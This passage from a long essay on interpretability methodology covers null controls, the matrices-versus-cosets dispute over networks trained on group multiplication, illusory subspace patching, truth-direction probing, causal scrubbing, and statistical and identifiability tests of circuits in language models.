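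In the other two main models, the effects were either indistinguishable from zero or about 0.01% of the effect of changing the opinion. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, for which Eftekharizadeh set the direction to the value it would have had if the expert had recommended a different option, rather than erasing it. The effect was only 0.00047, but it exceeded both nulls in every repetition, and the scrambled-label direction reproduced just 16 to 23% of it.

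However, the real intervention changed the activations nearly three times as much as the scrambled one and about twelve times as much as the random one. If effects are proportional to the size of the change, equal changes would raise the scrambled direction's share to between 40 and 65%, which might well fail the criterion. Changing the expert's recommendation also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the direction could represent agreement. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and both problems, without rescaling the results or changing the criterion.

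The study's design made it hard to drop an unwelcome result. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices and one for the final test, and fixed the controls and pass marks before analysing the final set. The study had to use the layer from which the expert's recommendation was easiest to recover, so nobody could choose a layer because the intervention worked there. This is much like preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, tests and pass marks in advance.

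On the second set of questions, erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018, which was distinguishable from zero, while neither null had an effect distinguishable from zero. A researcher who stopped there could have published that result in good faith, but on the final set the effect was −0.0006 and indistinguishable from zero.

When a claim fails its control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established", because the model might carry the expert's opinion in another direction or layer, or in a form this kind of edit can't disturb. A causal claim must pass its control, but the edits must also be comparable in size and the contrast must isolate the right property. These rules are useful beyond this study, though its results come from one author, an artificial cue and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

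### What random networks already contain

A critic could object that null controls are unfair because random networks have real structure. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a basic computation, preserving or amplifying patterns in its input, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation faithfully. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Alain and Bengio in which the activations of an untrained image network could be used to classify handwritten digits. If a random network and a trained one both have a feature for "Wednesday", it is still true that the trained network has one.

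The objection holds for some claims but not others. Suppose a probe for parts of speech scores equally well on a trained network and on random ones.

| Claim | What the match implies |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about parts of speech | The claim may well be true |
| The network learned to represent parts of speech | The probe's score is no evidence for this |
| The middle layers work out parts of speech | The score is no evidence for this either, and the researcher should check what the embeddings contain |
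| The network uses parts of speech to predict the next word | The comparison doesn't test this, so she needs an intervention |

Researchers seldom make only the first claim, because they usually study a trained network to find out what it learned. But a match doesn't refute the other claims. The trained network might represent parts of speech differently and happen to get the same score, as the features in Heap and colleagues' trained models differed from those in the random ones. The researcher then needs a measure that can detect the difference.

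Scrambled labels can also leave real structure behind. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled directions came from the same activation differences as the real ones, and all of those differences arose from changing the expert's recommendation. Scrambling mixed the differences but did not remove them, so erasing a scrambled direction could still remove some information about the recommendation. Part of the 61 to 76% may reflect this rather than a fault in the method. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges another imperfection, that scrambling changes which options are paired, and describes the comparison as a stress test, not a way to isolate the expert's recommendation.

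A null can be too strong, but it can also be too weak to rule out a rival hypothesis. The researcher whose false sentences mostly contain "not" might find that a probe separates her sentences even in a random network, which can preserve the presence of a word. This would alert her to a problem with her dataset. If she then balances the wording, the probe may drop to chance on the random network but still separate true from false on the trained one. That would be good evidence that training produced the difference. But a direction for plausible statements would also come from training and be missing from a random network, so this control can't show whether the direction she found represents truth or plausibility.

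## Experiments that separate two explanations of the same model

To find out whether her direction represents truth or plausibility, the researcher needs to test the trained network in a case where the two explanations predict different results.

### Deriving a prediction

The researcher first describes what the model does under each explanation. In one, it stores whether it classifies the statement as true, and in the other, it stores how likely the wording is. She then chooses an intervention, such as shifting the activations for false statements towards the "true" end of the direction, and lists what each explanation predicts for several measurements, such as the model's answers to three questions about the statement.

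| Question | If the direction represents truth | If it represents likely wording |
|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Moves towards yes | Moves towards yes |
| Is this a common thing to read? | Little change | Moves towards yes |
| Is this sentence in English? | No change | No change |

The researcher should ask the altered model whether the sentence is common, because the two explanations predict different answers. Asking whether it is true would not separate them, since Marks and Tegmark's truth and likelihood directions both changed the answer to that question. She should first check that the unaltered model rates popular myths as common and obscure facts as rare. If it treats "common" and "true" as the same question, both explanations predict the same answer here too.

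If the shift also changes the answer to the question about English, it is disturbing more than it should. As further checks, she should shift the activations equally far in an unrelated direction and confirm that the shifted activations resemble ones the model produces on ordinary text.

### From "this matters" to "this is what it does"

Hu and colleagues divide the path from an observation to a mechanism into five questions, and add that the choice of measurement affects all five answers.

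1. Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or some larger pattern the right thing to study?
2. Does the network use the information found there?
3. What operation does the component perform?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models?

The last answer can require a researcher to start over. For example, in some work, separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features but much the same subspaces, which are sets of directions taken together. A single study may address only some of the questions.

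An ablation can show that a component matters, but several explanations of what it does may predict the same damage. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing, which suggests that the region produces the song. The rival explanation is that the sudden change upsets other circuits that produce the song. If the region were essential, destroying it should end the song permanently, but the birds recover, which favours the rival explanation. Unlike sudden silencing, permanent damage gives the rest of the brain time to adapt.

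Their example of how components depend on one another comes from the mouse motor cortex. In a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues, a mouse had to wait before making a movement, and neural activity on both sides of its brain during the delay predicted the movement. Each side might hold the plan for the movement independently, the two might need each other to hold it, or each might serve as a backup for the other. The table gives simplified predictions for these three explanations and a fourth, in which another brain region restores the plan.

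| Explanation | Briefly silence one side | Briefly silence both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side holds the plan alone | That side doesn't recover | Neither recovers |
| Each side needs the other | Both lose the plan | Neither recovers |
| Either side can hold the plan and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither recovers |
| Another region restores the plan | The silenced side recovers | Both recover |
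| **Result** | **The silenced side recovered quickly** | **No recovery by the end of the delay** |

Both experiments were needed, because the result of silencing one side fits two explanations that can be told apart by silencing both. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are partly redundant and that their connection lets one restore the other.

Their paper argues from published examples and doesn't test whether researchers who ask these questions reach better explanations. Three disputes in interpretability show that it can be hard to find an experiment that decides between two explanations, even in very small networks.

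### How small networks combine shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as one of those 120. Researchers can train a small network to predict which one. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, so the task is called group multiplication. The network in this dispute has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and researchers can test it on every possible pair of shuffles.

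Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Such an assignment is a representation, written ρ. On this account the network looks up the matrices for shuffles *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c*:

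score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

Here tr means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, and the correct answer gets the highest score.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. Scores calculated from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The same two representations explained nearly all the variation in its input weights. They could also recover the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Finally, removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the main product matrix raised the network's loss, a measure of its errors, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing. Removing the parts that matched the separate inputs did not raise the loss.

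Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but proposed a different explanation, that each neuron detects whether the combined shuffle belongs to a certain set, such as the 24 shuffles that put card 1 in place 5. Such sets are called cosets.

A neuron can make this check by addition. Suppose the network gives places 1 to 5 the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first shuffle contributes the number for the place where it puts card 1. The second contributes minus the number for the place whose card it moves to place 5. If the first shuffle puts card 1 in place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second shuffle moves the card in place 4 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The total is zero only when card 1 ends in place 5, so the neuron fires only when card 1 ends somewhere else.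 The hidden layer turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of card and place, the network can identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's values followed cosets in 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six. Over 99.2% of neurons followed cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets lowered accuracy in only two of the 128 five-card networks, to 98% and 99%.

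They also re-examined the evidence for matrix multiplication. They proved that counting the cosets two shuffles share can produce the same pattern in the outputs, and pointed out that the ablations fit their account too. They found no evidence that the network stored or multiplied matrices, except for a very simple representation that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even. They then altered the networks to test the coset account, and the results matched its predictions.

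Those tests could have refuted the coset account, but they didn't separate it well from a rival. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that give useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset method.

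| Change to the network | Accuracy on five cards | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative totals positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that raises the totals | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that lowers the totals | 98% | 83.17% |

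Each change had effects in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had found it especially telling that the loss fell when they made negative totals positive, which they thought matrix multiplication didn't predict. The same change also lowered the loss on the clock. Wu and colleagues explain that it roughly doubles the strength of the network's outputs, and more confident outputs lower the loss when the network is already nearly always right.

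They also found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the main representation of the five-card group, each shuffle's matrix permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. These neurons are built from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and also follow cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

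This account also explained an unexpected result in the first paper. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn two representations about equally often, since their matrices were the same size, but in 50 training runs the networks learned one of them much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common one needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

To test their explanation more strictly, Wu and colleagues used it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can't guarantee much. Of 100 networks, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 and nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Many of the networks with no guarantee differed from the explanation in ways that Wu and colleagues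 could identify. A program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. They caution that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because they may have translated the explanation into a program too pessimistically.

No single experiment decided between matrices and cosets. The first two teams had correctly described the individual neurons but not how they worked together, and the third team made progress mainly by examining the weights more closely. The third team's account is the best supported, but they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. McCracken, Wei and colleagues later found exact and approximate cosets in networks trained on the symmetries of polygons (*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*).

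A newcomer to interpretability tried a more direct comparison in a LessWrong post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*. The post, which doesn't claim to settle the dispute, compares two groups that share many properties but differ in their subgroups and in the type of matrices that represent them. Cosets added no information beyond the representations the network had learned, but the test covered only normal subgroups, a special kind that makes up little of Stander and colleagues' account. A measure based on matrices differed between the groups, but in the opposite direction to the author's prediction. The author also wanted to remove everything in the activations that cosets couldn't express, but there was nothing to remove because the directions related to cosets filled all 64 dimensions of the model.

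Chughtai and colleagues could in principle have found the coset explanation, since they had all the weights they needed, cosets are standard group theory, and the five-card group has only 156 subgroups to check. But nobody had proposed it, and Stander and colleagues noticed it only after plotting one neuron's values before the step that removes negative totals. Stander and colleagues could also have tried their interventions on a clock with a prime number of hours, because Chughtai and colleagues had already trained networks on one. The method for guaranteeing accuracy wasn't published until 2024. Relations between the teams seem to have been good, since Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

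### Patching along a direction

Nanda also helped raise a rival explanation for the results of a common kind of patching experiment. A researcher who thinks a direction represents some property can replace only the part of an activation that lies along it. If the output changes as expected, she may conclude that the network uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the output can instead change because the patch activates a pathway the network normally doesn't use.

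Their example is a network with three neurons that outputs the same number it receives. Neuron A copies the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron B is always zero, though the output would add twice its value if it weren't. Neuron C copies the input and passes it to the output, so the output comes entirely from C. The table shows what happens when the input is 2 and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 6.

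| | A | B | C | Output (2B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2, no patch | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 6, no patch | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Input 2, patch C | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Input 2, patch A and B completely | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 2, patch only the diagonal between A and B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The last row shows the illusion. On a graph with A on one axis and B on the other, the two inputs are the points (2, 0) and (6, 0). Moving along the diagonal changes A and B equally. To match the second input's position along the diagonal, the patch adds 2 to each neuron, moving the first input to (4, 2). B is now active, although no ordinary input activates it, and the output changes to 6, just as it does when the researcher patches C. She could easily conclude that the diagonal carries the number through the network.

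Checking the size of the patch wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patch moves the point by about 2.8, less than the distance of 4 between the two natural points. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that the same can happen with directions found by training, where an edit no larger than the natural difference can still activate a dormant pathway. If the training rewards directions for changing the output, it will also tend to favour directions that activate such pathways, whatever the researcher hopes to find.

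Makelov and colleagues suggest separating the direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that can affect them, then patching only the second part. In the example, the second part is B, which is zero for both inputs, so patching it alone leaves the output at 2 and reveals the illusion. If patching B had changed the output, that would have been evidence against an illusion. They also recommend checking how much each part varies on ordinary inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies.

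They found a similar pattern in a language model completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer, which should include anything the direction carries, increased the preference by 8%.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied shuffles) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations most researchers would want to accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* summarises their view that such effects can still be meaningful, and notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. A larger effect is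 therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that a direction is illusory.

Researchers can accept the arithmetic of the three-neuron example and still disagree about how often real experiments resemble it, and about whether an effect that passes through a normally inactive pathway is evidence of what the network represents. The answer to the second question depends partly on the claim. The pathway matters a great deal if a researcher claims that the network uses the direction to process ordinary text, but not if she claims only that she can control the output by changing the direction.

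Earlier users of the method could have run most of these checks. They had access to the weights, and patching a whole layer is easier than finding a direction within it. But they had no reason to suspect a dormant pathway, even after a successful patch.

### The search for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark found their truth direction with sentences that people had labelled true or false. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's activations for both versions. She then trains a probe to minimise

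loss = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids committing itself by answering 0.5 to everything. A perfect truth detector has a loss of zero, and Burns and colleagues found that the resulting probes could often answer questions accurately.

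The rival explanation, from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, is that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent, which may or may not be truth. They proved that probes for many other features also have a loss of zero. For example, suppose a researcher adds the word "Banana" to half of her questions and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word in both versions of each question. A probe could answer 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" on every Banana question, and the reverse on every Shed question. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it never hesitates, so its loss is

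(1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0

This is as good as the perfect truth detector's, although the probe ignores what the question asks.

The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by adding distractors to the text. They added random words to questions about whether film reviews were positive, and in other experiments they added the opinion of an invented character called Alice. These additions should have made little difference if the method picked out truth, but should have changed what the probes detected if it picked out prominent features. The probes often learned to detect the added word or Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

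The planted distractors are good evidence against the claim that consistency identifies truth. They don't show that models lack a truth direction, or that the original probes found something else. In questions without a planted word, the right answer might well be the most prominent feature, so both explanations predict that the method will often succeed there.

Burns and colleagues had anticipated the simplest version of this rival explanation, in which the probe only detects whether the text ends in "yes" or "no". They removed that difference by subtracting the average activation for each ending. Another team extended the concern to features in general. The experiment that decided between the two explanations required only a few extra words in the prompts, so Burns and colleagues could have run it with the tools they already had.

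*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) still describes their result as showing that models represent whether something is factual even when they give the wrong answer. A consistency test alone can't establish this, because a probe for another feature could pass it too.

Recent work has ruled out some rival explanations for truth directions found with labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests whether the probe itself could create the direction. It trains four kinds of probe on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about which class an animal belongs to. On new statements, all four scored a perfect 1.0 with the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. The model's training had therefore produced whatever the probes were detecting, at least on this dataset.

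Support for the rival explanation based on negation depends on the layer. In the early layers, the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found counts against a general truth direction, as do the failures on negated statements that other teams reported earlier. But in the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked well on negated ones. A direction that only responded to "not" would not explain this result.

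By 2026, researchers had good evidence that trained models contain directions that separate many true statements from false ones, and that some of these directions work across subjects and wordings. They had much less evidence that the directions represent truth rather than plausibility or common belief. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need statements that most people believe but that the model has learned are false, and a way to confirm what the model has learned without using the direction she is testing.

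## Trying to refute a full account of a circuit

A researcher who explains a whole circuit makes many more claims than one who explains a single direction. She names a set of components, assigns each a function, says which ones pass information to which, and implies that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the task. Any of these claims could be wrong while the others are right, so she needs a test that covers them all together and that a wrong account would probably fail.

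### What makes a test hard to pass

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He preferred bold theories to cautious ones because they rule out more, so more observations could contradict them. For example, "This component recalls Chicago's country and affects the answer in no other way" rules out far more than "The later layers help to recall Chicago's country."

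Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply Popper's standard of falsifiability to interpretability. They think research based on interventions meets it better than heatmaps and similar pictures do, but still call its hypotheses only "weakly to moderately falsifiable". Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one. Several features may also seem to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. A researcher can keep her claim in all of these cases if she hasn't said in advance which behaviours and inputs should change. Lee and colleagues ask for a stable component, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure. They argue from published examples and don't count how many claims fall short.

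A claim can be falsifiable and still have passed only easy tests. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including anything the researcher tried earlier. An explanation that failed several versions of a test before passing one gains little support, even if the published version looks hard to pass.

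A failed test can also be hard to interpret. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and on other theories. A failed prediction therefore shows that something is wrong, but not whether it is the hypothesis. Suppose an explanation implies that a component is irrelevant, but setting its activation to zero ruins the model's answer. The explanation may be wrong, or zero may be a value that the component never takes on ordinary text. A researcher who likes her explanation will be tempted to blame the choice of zero, and she may be right. She can check by replacing the activation with one from another ordinary input.

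### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues wrote Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022 because researchers were checking each explanation with ad hoc tests. They wanted one procedure that derives the test from the explanation itself. If an explanation is right, some activations should be interchangeable, so swapping them should not make the model perform worse.

Their illustration is a network that receives three numbers. The explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. The researcher tests this in four steps:

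1. She writes down what each component computes and which inputs it uses.
2. She works out which activations should be interchangeable. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's activation on one should serve equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input.
3. She starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each activation with one chosen at random from those the explanation allows. A single run may combine pieces of many inputs.
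4. She measures the network's loss over many such runs and compares it with the usual loss.

She can express the result as a share of the network's performance:

recovered share = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − model loss)

The random loss is what she gets by shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer match the network's outputs. With a random loss of 1.0, a scrubbed loss of 0.36 and a model loss of 0.2, the recovered share is

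(1.0 − 0.36) ÷ (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.8

Chan and colleagues first used the method on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They thought the network's output depended mostly on three attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. They thought two of the heads checked that the string started with an opening parenthesis and had as many opening as closing ones, while the third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. This account recovered 88% of performance when they specified how the first two heads got their information, 84% when they added details for the third head instead, and 72% when they did both.

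They also tested a well-known explanation of induction, which is how a model continues a sequence it has already seen (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley"). The simple version recovered 35%. They then let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added more paths for information, and reached 86%. Because they revised the explanation in response to its scores, the 86% supports it less strongly than the same score would have on a first attempt.

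More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more swaps. An explanation on which every difference between inputs matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100% and explains nothing. A researcher can therefore get a high score by being vague, which is the opposite of what Popper recommended.

A false explanation can also pass because its errors cancel out. Some networks contain attention heads that suppress a rule of thumb in case it doesn't apply. On text where the rule does apply, these heads only make predictions worse, so leaving them out of the explanation improves its score. If this lowers the loss by 0.1 and overlooking a useful component raises it by 0.1, the share of loss recovered would be 100% despite both mistakes. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add whichever details change the explanation's score most.

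The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every true statement in a dataset is plausible and every false one implausible, sorting activations by truth allows the same swaps as sorting them by plausibility. One reader suggested adding swaps that should change the answer and checking that they do. A member of the team replied that such swaps could push the network so far from its ordinary inputs that a correct explanation might fail the test, which is another instance of Duhem's problem.

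The method also has no agreed pass mark. A few months after publication, a member of the team wrote in the comments that they had thought they knew how to interpret the scores, but were actually "pretty confused". One author later said the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The same author guessed that few others had adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. If the guess is right, that would be confirmation bias in the choice of method. However, another commenter pointed out that researchers had used the method on small networks with some success.

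### Statistical tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set a pass mark before each test. Three of their tests check for properties that an ideal circuit would have.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to do better on a random example. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
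- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how little changed when they removed a connection from one of these.

They tried the tests on six circuits. They knew two were correct because other researchers had compiled those networks from written programs. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained networks.

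| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Indirect object identification, now the standard example in circuit research, means completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuits for this task and for later years both come from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, while the two circuits that passed at least one test come from toy networks. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit without making either noticeably less faithful.

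All four discovered circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The two from GPT-2 were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the network. The proposed circuits do matter to the network's behavior, but they are not the complete and minimal mechanisms that the word "circuit" suggests.

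A pass in the three strict tests is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes unless the data reveal a problem, so a bad circuit could pass because the sample was too small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests, so nobody knows how severe those tests are. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the network but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was much better than the network on half of the examples and much worse on the other half would pass.

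Comparisons with random circuits can also be too easy to pass because a researcher usually searches through many candidates and reports the best, while the random circuits aren't selected this way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a fairer comparison that swaps the labels within pairs of examples and repeats the entire search. A set of components that beats the results of these searches is unlikely to score well because of the search alone. According to the paper, this doesn't make the set minimal or the only one that would work.

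### Tests matched to the claim

An experiment that severely tests one claim about a circuit may not test another claim at all. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons that mattered when a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons also mattered for reworded questions and for ten new questions, where zeroing them reduced the preference by 24%. A researcher could easily conclude from these results that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.

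Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, and the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. A neuron's activation typically differed from its average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Setting the neurons to zero had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. The comparison with random neurons was a reasonable test of whether these neurons mattered, but not a severe test of what they represented, because they would have passed it whether or not they carried information about particular cities.

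A researcher can also make a test easier to pass by keeping more of the network than her explanation mentions. A circuit consists of particular connections, but many researchers test one by keeping every outgoing connection from each of its components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit.

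### How many explanations fit the same network

Even if a circuit passes every test a researcher can think of, another circuit might pass them too. This is the problem of identifiability, and in a small enough network researchers can measure it by trying every possible circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

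They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical operations, such as AND and OR. A single neuron can fit more than one operation. If its activation can be 0, 1 or 2, depending on the inputs, the researcher has to decide which of these values count as "on".

| Inputs | Activation | "On" means 1 or more | "On" means 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | On | Off |
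| 1 and 0 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | On | On |
| **Operation** | | **OR** | **AND** |

Both labels fit the neuron's behaviour perfectly. Such choices multiply across a circuit, and the 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either. They counted a match as perfect only if the network responded to swapped activations exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score in an intervention test didn't show which algorithm the network used.

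When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

A faithfulness score can't help a researcher choose among the 85 circuits because they all score perfectly. Each predicts the same outputs, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1.

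The totals exaggerate the conflict somewhat. The neuron in the table counts how many inputs are 1, which explains why both labels fit. Méloux and colleagues allowed only interpretations with two values, on and off, so their search couldn't have found the counting description. Two circuits can also both be capable of the same task, and they become rivals only when a researcher claims that one is the mechanism the network uses.

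### Multiple circuits in language models

Researchers can't try every circuit in a language model, but they can look for a second one that works. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit identified the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off.

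Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation and that none is merely a backup, but one of their own results leaves room for doubt. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. The 96 connections the circuits share may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere with the second circuit. Either way, a circuit that can perform the task alone may not be performing it when the whole network is running.

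Yavuz examined redundancy on a smaller scale, using riddles that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made three models rank "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons for each riddle and model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the top-ranked answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, but Yavuz chose the threshold separating more and less confident cases after seeing some of the results.

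Different networks can also perform a task equally well with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in the remaining one.

Researchers disagree about whether circuits that look different work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 sequence-copying circuits extracted using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The team also trained six models to follow two rules that used different components,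 and their method detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they found no difference in how the copying circuits work only because their tests were too weak.

*Explanation Multiplicity* reports nearly the opposite for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Half the pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections, and their functions agreed barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). About 48% of the circuits led to the conclusion that the early layers contributed most, while 44% pointed to the late layers.

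The two studies' results may differ because the first changed only the words and reran the same method, whereas the second also changed the method, the measure of success and the size of the circuit. A circuit with ten connections may have little in common with one that has a thousand. When *Explanation Multiplicity* compared only circuits of the same size, pairs still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contained some information about where the behaviour came from, but a researcher who published just one of them could have pointed readers to the wrong end of the network. This result comes from one model and one task.

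### Whether there has to be one true explanation

One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, treating explanations as useful models rather than discoveries of the one true algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues also appealed to prediction and control in the dispute over dormant pathways.

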